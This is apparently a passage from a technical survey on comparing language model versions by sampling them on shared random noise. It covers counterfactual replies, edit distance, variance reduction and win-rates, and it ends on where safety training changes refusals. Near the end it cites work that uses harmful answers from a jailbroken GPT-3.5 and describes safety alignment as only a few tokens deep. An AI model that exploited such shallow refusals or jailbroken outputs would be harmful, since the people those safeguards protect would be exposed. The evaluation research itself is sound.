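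Since data can't determine which mechanism is correct, Lorberbom and colleagues choose one that is useful, for example one that gives the least noisy estimate of a treatment's effect. They define a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max, all with the same output probabilities, and train a member of the family on the kind of comparison they care about. The trained mechanisms gave less variable estimates than Gumbel-max, including on comparisons outside the training set. This lower variance is a good reason to use them for estimating averages, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened in a particular case.

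### Tokens and meanings

Even with a known sampler, stability applies to individual tokens, not to their meanings. Suppose a reply can open with "Sorry" or "I", which both begin refusals, or with "Sure". The base model gives these openings probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, and the tuned model gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so refusals rise from 50% to 60%. But the probability of "Sorry" falls by a larger factor than that of "Sure", so stability allows "Sorry" to become "Sure". On shared Gumbel noise this happens in 7.2% of draws, while 17.2% go from compliance to refusal. An evaluator who reads the pairs would find refusals that training had apparently removed, although training had mostly changed how refusals are worded.

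Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, make a broader objection to token-level counterfactuals. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual reuses the noise recovered from that choice to infer what the model would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle. The noise favours the token "2" again, but option 2 is now to face the lion. A cautious choice becomes a reckless one because the noise is tied to the token rather than to the action it stands for.

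When only the model changes, both versions get the same prompt, so option 2 has the same meaning for both. The objection is stronger after the replies first differ, because the versions then have different contexts and the same token may serve a different function in each.

Pona and colleagues propose sorting replies into categories, such as cautious and courageous, and working out the counterfactual category before choosing any words. On choice-based games, short biographies and Reddit comments, their counterfactuals kept the meaning of the original more consistently than those produced by the method of Ravfogel and colleagues. Their method needs samples from the model but not its logits. It also needs a set of categories, which an expert or a second language model can supply, and an assumption about how chance affects the category.

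With only two categories, refusal and compliance, stability would give a single answer. In the earlier example, exactly 4% of cases would be newly refused and none would go the other way. But assuming stability here means assuming that safety training never turned a refusal of that prompt into compliance, which an evaluator would want to check.

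## What paired replies have shown so far

Researchers have mostly used paired replies to look for side effects. They change a model, or one word of its text, run it again on the same noise, and see what else changes in the output. The main experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Most of these experiments measured change by counting edits between two texts, which is a less reliable measure of how much a model changed than it seems.

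### Editing, steering and tuning

Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT on GPT2-XL, a method that changes a single fact by rewriting a small part of the model's weights. They edited one copy to place the Louvre in Rome and another to place koalas in New Zealand. They also used steering, which shifts a network's internal activations while it runs, to try to make a copy of Llama 3 8B more truthful. In both models, they made the activations for men's biographies statistically resemble those for women's. Finally, they compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

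The prompts were the first five words of 500 random sentences from Wikipedia, and were unrelated to museums, koalas or instructions. The original model continued each prompt for up to 25 tokens. The researchers then recovered noise that fitted the continuation and ran the altered model with that noise. They scored each pair by normalised edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical.

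The knowledge edits changed the text least, with distances of 10% to 15%. After instruction tuning, the text described an Egyptian athlete as a squash player instead of a weightlifter, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as a correction. Another man was a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the original model's text and a politician in the new text, although he was really an academic. Other changes were harmless, such as when the ending of "It was also included on" changed from a vinyl single to a live album, because many endings fit that sentence.

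The paper prints five random pairs for each altered model. For the two knowledge edits, eight of the ten pairs are identical. In one of the other two, the koala edit changed the stated location of a moth species from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. All twenty pairs for steering and instruction tuning differ.

### How to read an edit distance

Many identical texts and a few very different ones are what we'd expect from a slight change to the model. Suppose that two models agree on each token with probability c, and that nothing matches after the first difference. The expected distance over n tokens is then

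$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}c^k$$

| Disagreement per token | Distance over 25 tokens | Distance over 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 64% |
| 5% | 45% | 92% |
| 10% | 67% | 96% |

If the models had a 1% chance of disagreeing at each token, 78% of 25-token texts would be identical, which is close to the eight in ten that the paper reports. The true disagreement rate after the knowledge edits is probably a little higher, since some words match even after the first difference. But the same 1% rate would give an edit distance of 64% if the texts were 250 tokens long. Edit distance mainly reflects how early the texts first differ, and it soon approaches its maximum.

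Ravfogel and colleagues don't report how far apart two independent continuations by the unaltered model typically are. Two identical models on the same noise have a distance of zero, so we can tell that steering and tuning changed something, but not how large the change was. Suppose the distance after tuning is 65%. If independent continuations were typically 70% apart, the tuned model's text would be hardly closer to the original than a second sample from the unaltered model. If they were 95% apart, tuning would have preserved much of the original text.

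The paper's appendix seems to include a small accidental baseline for how much two replies from the same model differ. The unaltered Llama 3 continued the same five prompts once for the steering tests and once for the tuning test, with different results. In one continuation, a film stars M. G. Vassanji, "a renowned Canadian author", and in the other it stars M. G. Srinivas. If the same model wrote both, as the paper's description implies, its two continuations seem to differ about as much as the pairs meant to show the effect of tuning. Five prompts are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the baseline could be high.

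The methods are also hard to rank. The researchers couldn't get MEMIT to work on Llama 3, and they tested instruction tuning only on that model, so differences between the methods' results may be partly due to the models. The fairest comparison is within GPT2-XL, where steering changed all five of the printed texts and the knowledge edits changed two of ten.

### The Louvre in Rome

A separate test used prompts about the Louvre. The researchers kept 75 of the original model's texts that mentioned both the museum and Paris, and generated a counterfactual for each. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals and still in Paris in the rest.

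The edit seems to have worked about half the time, but the prompts may have lowered that figure. Three of the thirteen prompts already name Paris, for instance "Paris is home to museums such as", which makes it hard for the edited model to put the Louvre in Rome. Pairing the replies also adds little to this number, because the original model presumably almost always puts the Louvre in Paris. Sampling the edited model on fresh noise should therefore give a similar share of replies that put it in Rome.

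The pairs are more useful for seeing what else changed. In one pair, the original model's reply is that a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and the edited model's reply is that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. As with the earlier Louvre pair, the switch to a pope could be a side effect of the edit or a natural continuation after "Rome".

### Changing a word instead of the model

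Chatzi and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text of its answers. They had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B answer 2,000 questions from real chat logs. They then replaced one random token in the first half of each answer with another token the model might have picked there, and separately did the same in the second half. After each replacement, the model rewrote everything after the new token twice, once on the original noise and once on fresh noise as a baseline.

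For both models, rewrites on reused noise were closer to the original by edit distance than those on new noise. Llama's rewrites were closer than Ministral's whether or not the noise was reused, so raw distances can't be compared across models without a baseline for each. With Llama, the researchers also tried an inverse-CDF sampler. Reusing its random numbers also brought rewrites closer to the original, but less than reusing Gumbel noise did.

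The same set-up could serve as a control when comparing two versions of a model, with the tuned model's token as the replacement. Over many replies, it would measure how much one changed token alters the rest of the reply without any retraining. Only differences beyond that amount would need to be attributed to training.

In the story about Captain Lyra, the effect of changing one word varied widely. When the captain was renamed Maeve, the version sampled with fresh noise departed from the original after a few tokens and became a tale about a goddess and eternal youth. The version sampled with reused noise followed the original for longer. Renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeats Lyra. Deleting the word "trusty" from the first sentence changed only the last few words of the story, where a captain "forever haunted by the what-ifs" became one "forever lost at sea". The deletion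 didn't misalign the noise for the rest of the story, because the algorithm resumes the original noise where the edited passage ends.

### Fictional census records

Chatzi and colleagues also reused noise to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people. Each record gave a person's age, sex and race, followed by other details such as occupation, income and education. They then changed the sex or race in a record and had the model rewrite the rest using the same noise.

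In Llama's 114 usable records, men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed a man to a woman, his income usually stayed the same or fell, and when they changed a woman to a man, hers usually stayed the same or rose. This also happened when they kept occupation and the other earlier details fixed and let the model rewrite only the income. With Ministral, changing people from Asian American to Black moved their occupations away from science and engineering and towards the humanities.

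The paired replies showed a pattern that the medians did not, because each person was compared with themselves, at the same age and with the same random noise. Switching the sex and sampling on fresh noise should give the same average shift, but with more scatter. The share of people whose income "stayed the same" is less reliable, since another sampler could give a different share from the same probabilities.

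Safety training could produce a similar pattern. If a tuned model refuses some prompts more often and others less often, its overall refusal rate may not change, so detecting the difference would require comparing the models prompt by prompt.

### Tokens or meanings

Edit distance does not distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. Turning Lyra's sad ending into a happy one may take fewer edits than rephrasing a paragraph. McNichols and colleagues asked four teachers to judge how similar rewritten summaries were to the students' own, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with a score based on edit distance.

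Pona and colleagues object to using tokens even for the counterfactual itself, since in their bear-and-lion example the noise from a cautious choice favours a reckless one. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Put the observed action in a category, here "cautious", and infer the noise behind the category rather than the token.
2. Use this noise to work out how likely each category is in the new situation.
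3. Choose an action by taking the model's ordinary probabilities and rescaling them within each category to match step 2.

With P for the ordinary probabilities in the new situation and P′ for the counterfactual ones, the last step is

$$P'(a)=\sum_y P'(y)\,\frac{P(y\mid a)\,P(a)}{P(y)},$$

where a is an action and y a category. Suppose the model would ordinarily face the lion half the time and choose the two cautious options 30% and 20% of the time. If step 2 gives caution a probability of 0.9, the cautious options rise to 54% and 36%, and facing the lion falls to 10%. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging over all possible noise brings back the model's ordinary probabilities.

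Researchers first tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for harm, deception and other conduct. In one example, the model had chosen option 0, which caused physical harm. In a new scene, token-level noise made option 0 more likely regardless of what that option did, while the category method made the harmful options more likely. The new scene also had an extra option with no recovered noise, so the researchers had to fill in a zero. They report only illustrative cases from these games and give no overall success rate.

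The other two tests have numbers. In Bios, GPT2-XL continued 250 short biographies from their first eight tokens, before and after the researchers steered it from male towards female biographies. In GoEmotions, which consists of Reddit comments, they replaced the last token of the prompt. They sorted the results either with a trained classifier or by topics that another language model had proposed, and counted how often the most likely category changed:

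| Test and model | Categories | Token-level noise | Category method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bios, GPT2-XL | Professions | 40% | 4% |
| Bios, GPT2-XL | Proposed topics | 38% | 12% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 32% | 2% |
| GoEmotions, GPT2-XL | Proposed topics | 54% | 27% |
| GoEmotions, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotions | 37% | 5% |
| GoEmotions, Llama 3.2 1B | Proposed topics | 67% | 41% |

The category method has a built-in advantage in this contest, because it tries to preserve the very category that the researchers then check.

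### When only the model changes

The Bios test comes closest to comparing two model versions, since the prompt stays the same and only the model changes. The bear-and-lion problem can therefore arise only after the two replies first differ.

In one biography of a reporter, the original model writes that "this New Jersey native went on to do more than 40 stories". The steered model, sampled on the same noise, writes that the native went to Boston College and then earned a law degree. The texts first differ at the word after "went". After that, the noise that helped to choose the original's words about journalism is used to choose words about a legal career, where it has no particular relevance.

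Pona and colleagues treat the change of profession as a failure of the token-level method, but it is a result for someone who wants to know what steering did to the model. Two identical models would have produced the same biography, including the profession, so the 40% comes from the steering and its subsequent effects. A method that holds the profession steady would hide this. It also generates the wording afresh, so even two identical models would give different text, and an evaluator would lose the main advantage of shared noise.

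The 40% still needs a baseline, and another of the paper's measurements comes close to one. Using the steered model throughout, the researchers checked how often the original category was more likely on recovered noise than on fresh noise. If the noise held no information about the category, this should happen about half the time. For token-level noise, it happened 59% of the time with professions and 73% with proposed topics. In the Reddit test, the figure was 67% to 68% with emotions, but only 47% to 48% with topics. Token noise therefore seems to preserve a little meaning, but not reliably.

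### Does the noise itself carry meaning?

De Mijolla and colleagues measured this more directly by asking a model two wordings of the same question. They compared answers on independent noise, on noise shared by position, and on recycled noise, which carries over the unused part of each token's waiting time. A separate model scored similarity of meaning out of 100, and token overlap runs from 0 to 1:

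| Model | Meaning: independent, shared, recycled | Overlap: independent, shared, recycled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2, 76.7, 80.1 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0, 78.6, 80.9 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.6, 86.8, 87.4 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 86.3, 88.3, 88.6 | 0.35, 0.42, 0.44 |

For the two models without chat training, sharing noise more than doubled the overlap between answers and made them noticeably closer in meaning. The chat models gained only one or two points, probably because their independent answers were already similar. Safety researchers mostly study chat models, so they may find that shared noise changes the meaning of replies to ordinary questions less than the wording.

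Answers to different questions can share a style when they are sampled on the same noise. De Mijolla and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer 20 programming questions on each of 100 lists of recycled noise. With independent noise, 50% of pairs of answers matched in whether they opened with code, which implies that the model opened with code about half the time. With the same list, 73% of pairs matched. If v is the variance across lists in the chance of opening with code, the match rate is 0.5 + 2v, so v is 0.115 and the standard deviation is 0.34. A typical list therefore moved that chance from 50% to roughly 16% or 84%.

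That is a large effect, but the noise doesn't have to represent anything like a style to produce it. A high noise value for the token that opens a code block would be enough. The choice of programming language depends on more than that token, and it became only slightly more consistent, with the match rate for Python rising from 67% to 73%. De Mijolla and colleagues describe the noise as a set of preferences between tokens.

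In their system for rewriting students' work, McNichols and colleagues multiplied the recovered noise by an adjustable factor. Larger factors kept the rewrite closer to the student's text. More fresh noise would normally make the rewrite more random, so the recovered noise contained information about the original.

The noise was of little use by itself. Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites had an average similarity of 0.61 with the student's text in the prompt and 0.33 without it, about the same as with just an instruction to make minimal edits. Fine-tuning the model on student writing gave the noise much more influence and raised similarity to 0.80, but the rewrites then took almost no account of the target score. The system kept similarity high and followed the target score only after further training on pairs of better and worse examples.

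The researchers suggest that an ordinary model assigns students' mistakes such low probability that the recovered noise is "residual-like rather than meaningful". In their procedure, if the model's most probable token was a thousand times more probable than the student's word, the word receives noise of at least 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000. Only about one in twenty ordinary Gumbel numbers is above 3. When the model writes a new sentence, this large noise value still favours the word at the same position, even if the word no longer fits. An evaluator who recovers noise from a reply written by a person could have the same problem, and would do better to start with a reply generated by the base model.

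## Measuring average differences with fewer samples

An evaluator who only wants an average, such as how much safety training raised the refusal rate, doesn't need each paired reply to be a true counterfactual. Every coupling gives the same average difference in the long run, but sharing noise often lets the evaluator estimate it with fewer replies.

### Common random numbers

Give each reply a score, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Let A be the tuned model's score on a prompt and B the base model's. The variance of the difference is

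$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

With independent draws on one prompt, the covariance between the two models' results is zero. If shared noise tends to make both models refuse or both comply, the covariance is positive, and the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance. This method is called common random numbers, and Buffalo and colleagues describe it as a standard technique for comparing simulations.

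Suppose the first token decides whether a reply is a refusal, and on some prompt the base model refuses 10% of the time and the tuned model 14%. With independent draws, the variance of the difference per pair is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.210. With shared noise, the tuned model refuses whenever the base model does, so they refuse together 10% of the time. The covariance is therefore 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.14, or 0.086. Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance to 0.038, about 5.5 times smaller.

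With 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points for independent draws and 0.9 for shared noise. The 4-point rise is about 2 standard errors from zero with independent draws, which is barely convincing, but 4.6 standard errors from zero with shared noise. Independent draws would need about 2,700 pairs to reach the same standard error as shared noise.

Whole replies are rarely coupled so tightly. In the earlier example, where 7% of pairs change from compliance to refusal and 3% change the other way, the variance of the difference within a pair is 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04², or about 0.098, which is a little under half the variance with independent draws.

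Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives a rule of thumb for two systems with equally variable scores. If their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, pairing gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs. A correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to ten times as many runs, a correlation of zero gives no benefit, and a negative correlation makes pairing worse than independent runs. Sharma tested this on a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes under the two policies had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, the independent 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.097 to 0.018, and pairing narrowed it to −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero. But a seed in that simulator sets the starting conditions of the whole economy. A language model's seed has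 a much less lasting influence, because the noise no longer lines up once two replies have diverged.

### When shared noise is sure to help

In a paper presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise lowers the variance in two settings. In the first, the reply is one of two single tokens, such as "true" and "false", and the variance falls for any two models if the sampler has counterfactual stability. In the second, the reply can be any single token and exactly one is correct. The variance then falls with Gumbel noise if the two models' probabilities are close enough, though the proof gives no threshold for how close.

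The closeness condition turns out to be unnecessary. By the agreement formula, two models with probabilities p and q both pick the correct token j on shared Gumbel noise with probability 1 divided by the sum of max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j) over all tokens i. With independent draws, the probability is

$$p_j q_j = \frac{1}{\left(\sum_i \dfrac{p_i}{p_j}\right)\left(\sum_i \dfrac{q_i}{q_j}\right)}$$

Multiplying out these two sums gives a larger value than the sum of maximums, so the covariance is positive no matter how different the models are. Their similarity affects only the size of the covariance.

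Even when several tokens count as refusals, shared Gumbel noise can't raise the variance of the estimated difference. Raising the noise value on any token can only push both models in the same direction, towards refusing if the token is a refusal and away from it otherwise. Harris's inequality then rules out a negative covariance. This guarantee doesn't extend to longer replies, because the same noise can favour a refusal after one opening and compliance after another.

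### Results on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. They told the models to reply with only a letter and ran every question with ten seeds at temperature 0.7. On college computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise to estimate the average difference between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to within about 3.4 percentage points. For the most similar models, they needed up to 75% fewer samples, equivalent to cutting the variance to a quarter.

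The savings were less dependable on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which contains programming problems. On both, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama 3.1 8B with its 8-bit copy, but it didn't help with very different models, whose scores were essentially uncorrelated. Among pairs drawn from eight Qwen models, shared noise saved at least 10% of samples for about 61% of pairs on GSM8K, 40% on MMLU and 32% on HumanEval. HumanEval requires a whole program rather than a letter or a number, so the replies have more chances to diverge.

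Zhang and colleagues tested shared noise on long replies from versions of one model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and compared the original with checkpoints after 10, 50 and 250 steps. The models answered 128 open-ended prompts in up to 768 tokens, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Shared Gumbel noise reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 of its value with independent draws. The same precision therefore takes 23% to 32% fewer samples, a useful saving but much smaller than the 5.5-fold gain in the one-token example.

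### When sampling is unnecessary

If the reply is a single letter, one pass through the network gives the probability of every option. The probability of the correct letter is the model's expected score on that question, so the evaluator can compute the difference between two models without sampling error. In the refusal example, the evaluator could compute the 10% and 14% from the two models' logits. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this for questions with two possible answers. It also applies to their other proof, which concerns single-token replies too, so both proofs cover cases where sampling is unnecessary.

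Exact calculation also works for answers of a few tokens when there are few enough possible answers to list, as in Ansari's experiment with random numbers. Coupling two models requires access to their next-token probabilities, so an evaluator who can do it can usually do the exact calculation too. Shared noise is useful when replies are so long that there are too many possibilities to list. For models that reason at length and then answer with a letter, the evaluator can combine the two methods by sampling the reasoning on shared noise and computing the probabilities of the final letters from the logits.

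### Noise from the choice of prompts

Sampling is only one source of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For a question x,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A-B \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A-B \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

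Shared random numbers can reduce only the prediction noise. In the earlier example, the base model always refuses the same 10 of 100 prompts, and the tuned model always refuses those 10 and 4 others. Independent draws already give a variance of 0.038 in that case, and coupling can't lower it. Larsen found that models consistently refused most of the harmful prompts in his test, so on a benchmark like his, shared noise would mainly help with borderline prompts.

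Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually makes up most of the total noise. He proposes reducing it by averaging several answers to each question. HumanEval has 164 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 percentage points if the evaluator treats the two models' results as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

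The MMLU results show that fixing the random seed also helps when the models are similar but not identical. Wang's criticism that the method is "brittle" because it only works on exactly the same model is therefore too strong. But averaging works for any pair of models, and an evaluator can combine the two methods by averaging over several coupled pairs.

Either method helps most when the versions are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from prediction noise. Averaging 36 predictions per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Shared noise would probably reduce the error much less on such tasks, because the outputs are long.

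The evaluator still needs a separate seed for each question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had small models answer the same benchmark many times. When all the questions in a pass shared one seed, particular groups of questions tended to be answered right or wrong together. For one model, the questions were mostly grouped by the letter of the correct answer, because noise that favours "B" at the answer position favours it on every question. Ali found no sign of such groups when every answer had its own seed.

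### Why win-rates depend on the coupling

Evaluators often ask a person or another model which of two replies is better. A model's win-rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. How the evaluator pairs the two models' replies can change the win-rate, but not the average difference in their scores, which always equals the difference between their average scores.

Suppose the judge prefers a refusal in the earlier example. With shared noise, the tuned model wins 4% of comparisons, the base model never wins, and the rest are ties. With independent draws, the tuned model wins 12.6% and the base model 8.6%. The tuned model's win rate is 4 percentage points higher than the base model's under both methods.

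With three or more models, the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one preferred answer and one other answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preferred answer, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of preferred answer, prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average over both prompts | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Average win-rate, independent draws | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 |
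| Average win-rate, shared noise | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

Model 1, the most accurate of the three, ranks first with shared noise but last with independent draws. On prompt 1, all three models are close to a coin toss, so independent draws produce many lucky wins, with slightly more for models 2 and 3. Shared noise removes these lucky wins, so model 1's advantage on prompt 2 decides the ranking.

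### Six models on 500 prompts

The researchers then compared six Llama models on 500 questions that people had put to chatbots. They used ten seeds per question and had GPT-4o judge each pair of replies, with ties allowed:

| Model | Win-rate, shared noise | Rank | Win-rate, independent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.367 | 1 | 0.386 | 1 |
| 8B, 8-bit copy | 0.356 | 2 | 0.383 | 1 |
| 8B, 4-bit copy | 0.334 | 3 | 0.346 | 3 |
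| 8B, another 4-bit copy | 0.316 | 4 | 0.331 | 4 |
| 3B | 0.279 | 5 | 0.283 | 5 |
| 1B | 0.165 | 6 | 0.166 | 6 |

Switching from independent to shared noise did not reverse the order of any two models. The original 8B model and its 8-bit copy tied for first with independent noise, but the original ranked ahead with shared noise. Win-rates fell most for models that had close variants in the comparison, partly because there were more ties. For example, the 8-bit copy tied with the original 24% more often with shared noise.

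In the other model families, shared noise ranked the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B and both compressed copies of Mistral 7B v0.3 above their originals, while independent draws left them tied. Compression is unlikely to improve a model, so the finer rankings, including the one that suggested a small loss of quality from compression, may reflect these particular prompts or the judge's taste.

The margins of error are also suspiciously small, at ±0.002 for the top Llama models. For 500 prompts to give a margin that small with data noise included, a model's win-rate would have to vary by only about 2 percentage points from prompt to prompt. The margins therefore probably apply only to these 500 prompts and not to new ones.

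### Which ranking is right

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent sampling may come from randomness, and their three-model example supports this. Examples where shared noise gives the worse answer are also easy to construct. Suppose one model always gives the preferred answer on one prompt and never on another, a second gives it 55% of the time on both, and a third 60% of the time on both. Their average accuracies are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Independent draws give win-rates of 0.213, 0.248 and 0.285, which rank the models correctly by accuracy. Shared noise gives 0.213, 0.138 and 0.175, which puts the least accurate model first.

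Both examples go wrong because a win-rate ignores losses. If the evaluator subtracts losses from wins, or counts a tie as half a win, both methods rank the models by accuracy. This remedy only works when each answer gets one of two grades.

Medical statisticians have studied outcomes with finer grades. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) describes a hypothetical treatment that helps the worst-off patients and harms the majority. Only 31% of patients do better with the treatment than they would without it, yet a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one 65% of the time. *Who's Winning?* (2026) calls such a conflict Hand's paradox. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) says that ruling it out requires strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

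The 65% win-rate is for independent draws and the 31% is for coupled draws. The independent win-rate is how often a user who sees one ordinary reply from each model would prefer the reply from the model being scored, so it better describes sites where people vote between two replies. The coupled win-rate is how often switching models would have improved a reply under one particular sampler.

The difference in average scores is the safest measure for deciding which version is better overall. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) points out that a difference in means describes both individuals and populations, so the two interpretations can't conflict.

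A judge's preferences don't always come from consistent scores, however. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge who prefers reply B to A, C to B, and A to C, and two models that each give the three replies equally often. The models behave identically, but one way of pairing their replies makes the second model win every time, and another makes it lose every time. With such a judge, an evaluator should sample the models independently or say exactly how they paired the replies.

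### Saving on scores

Judging a reply can cost more than generating it, particularly if people do the judging. If two models produce the same reply to the same prompt, one score is enough for both. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) uses maximal coupling to make these matches as frequent as possible. A single coupling generally can't be maximal for every pair in a group of models, but it can be maximal for each pair joined by a branch of a tree that connects them. The expected number of scores per round is then 1 plus the sum of the total variation distances between the joined pairs.

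For example, suppose a base model is followed by three successive checkpoints, each at a distance of 0.1 from the one before. Linking them in a chain takes 1.3 scores per round on average, compared with 4 for separate tests. Linking every checkpoint directly to the base model would take 1.6 if their distances from it are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

In Wen's experiments, the method's estimates were about as precise as those from full scoring. It needed about 80% as many scores for 12 models on RewardBench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two replies, and about 40% as many for six combinations of model and prompt format on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The method saves little when models rarely agree, and the experiments don't show how often long sampled replies would match, because the models' choices were fixed in advance.

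Zhang and colleagues go further in a November 2026 paper. If the evaluator only wants the difference between two models' average scores, a pair of identical replies contributes zero whatever its score, so the evaluator doesn't need to score it. Their program works out which scores cancel before collecting any, and gives exactly the same result as scoring everything. After small training updates, it removed 56% of the scores for one model and 90% for another, counting only those that remained after merging duplicates. An evaluator who also wants the base model's average has to collect all the scores.

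Those savings came from maximal coupling of whole replies. With Gumbel noise shared token by token, the program removed only 4% and 40%, because a single different token requires two new scores. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, maximal coupling of whole replies also reduced standard errors to 0.72 to 0.77 times those of independent sampling. To reach a chosen precision, it needed 8 replies per prompt where independent sampling needed 16, and the total cost of generation and scoring was 46% to 51% lower. The researchers tried only 4, 8 and 16 replies, so these results slightly overstate the method's advantage. Judging by the standard errors, matching 16 independent replies would take 8 to 10 coupled ones.

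The saving in samples shrank quickly as training went on. When the original model was compared with the checkpoint after 10 steps, 60% to 80% of the scores cancelled, but only 6% to 7% did after 250 steps.

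## Locating what safety training changed

Average scores can establish that a tuned model refuses more often than the base model, but not where in its replies training made the difference. "Where" can mean three things, and each needs its own method:

| What the evaluator wants to find | Method |
|---|---|
| The positions where the two next-token distributions differ | Calculate a divergence from both models' logits on the same text |
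| The position where a sampled reply first changes | Run both models on shared noise |
| The change that decided the outcome | Swap one token and resample the rest many times |

The methods can identify different places in the same reply. Suppose safety training changed the next-token distributions a lot at token 3, slightly at token 12 and moderately at token 40. At token 3 the tuned model is more likely to use a different greeting, and at token 40 it is more likely to stop and decline. On one draw of noise, the models might pick the same token at token 3 and different tokens at token 12. The largest divergence is then at token 3 and the first difference is at token 12, but the change that matters for safety is at token 40.

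### Divergence at each position

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the base model's probabilities and q for the tuned model's,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is 0.61 in the earlier three-token example, where training changed the probabilities of "Sure", "I" and "Here" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Exchanging p and q gives 0.78, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same order.

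Both models read the same text, so the divergence has no sampling error. The divergence also limits how often coupled replies can differ at that position. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.02 means a distance of at most 0.1. Models sampled with the same Gumbel noise then disagree on at most 18% of draws. The replacement probability, computed from the same logits, gives the exact figure for a particular token.

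### Early findings on chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding, then checked how highly the untuned base model ranked each token of the replies. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Here", and included words typical of refusals and safety warnings. The two models' next-token distributions became more alike as the replies went on.

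A token's rank can stay the same even when its probability changes a lot. If training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 51% to 99%, the token ranks first both times and counts as unchanged, even though the model now almost never complies. Replies can also diverge early when a large share of tokens is unchanged. The two models' greedy replies diverge at the first token that the base model does not rank first. If such tokens were spread evenly, the replies would match for only 3.5 tokens on average.

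In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They ran each model on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both pairs of models, the KL divergence between the base and chat versions was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

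When Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal before any safety training. According to the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models also refuse some requests without such an opening, so a refusal alone is not evidence of safety training.

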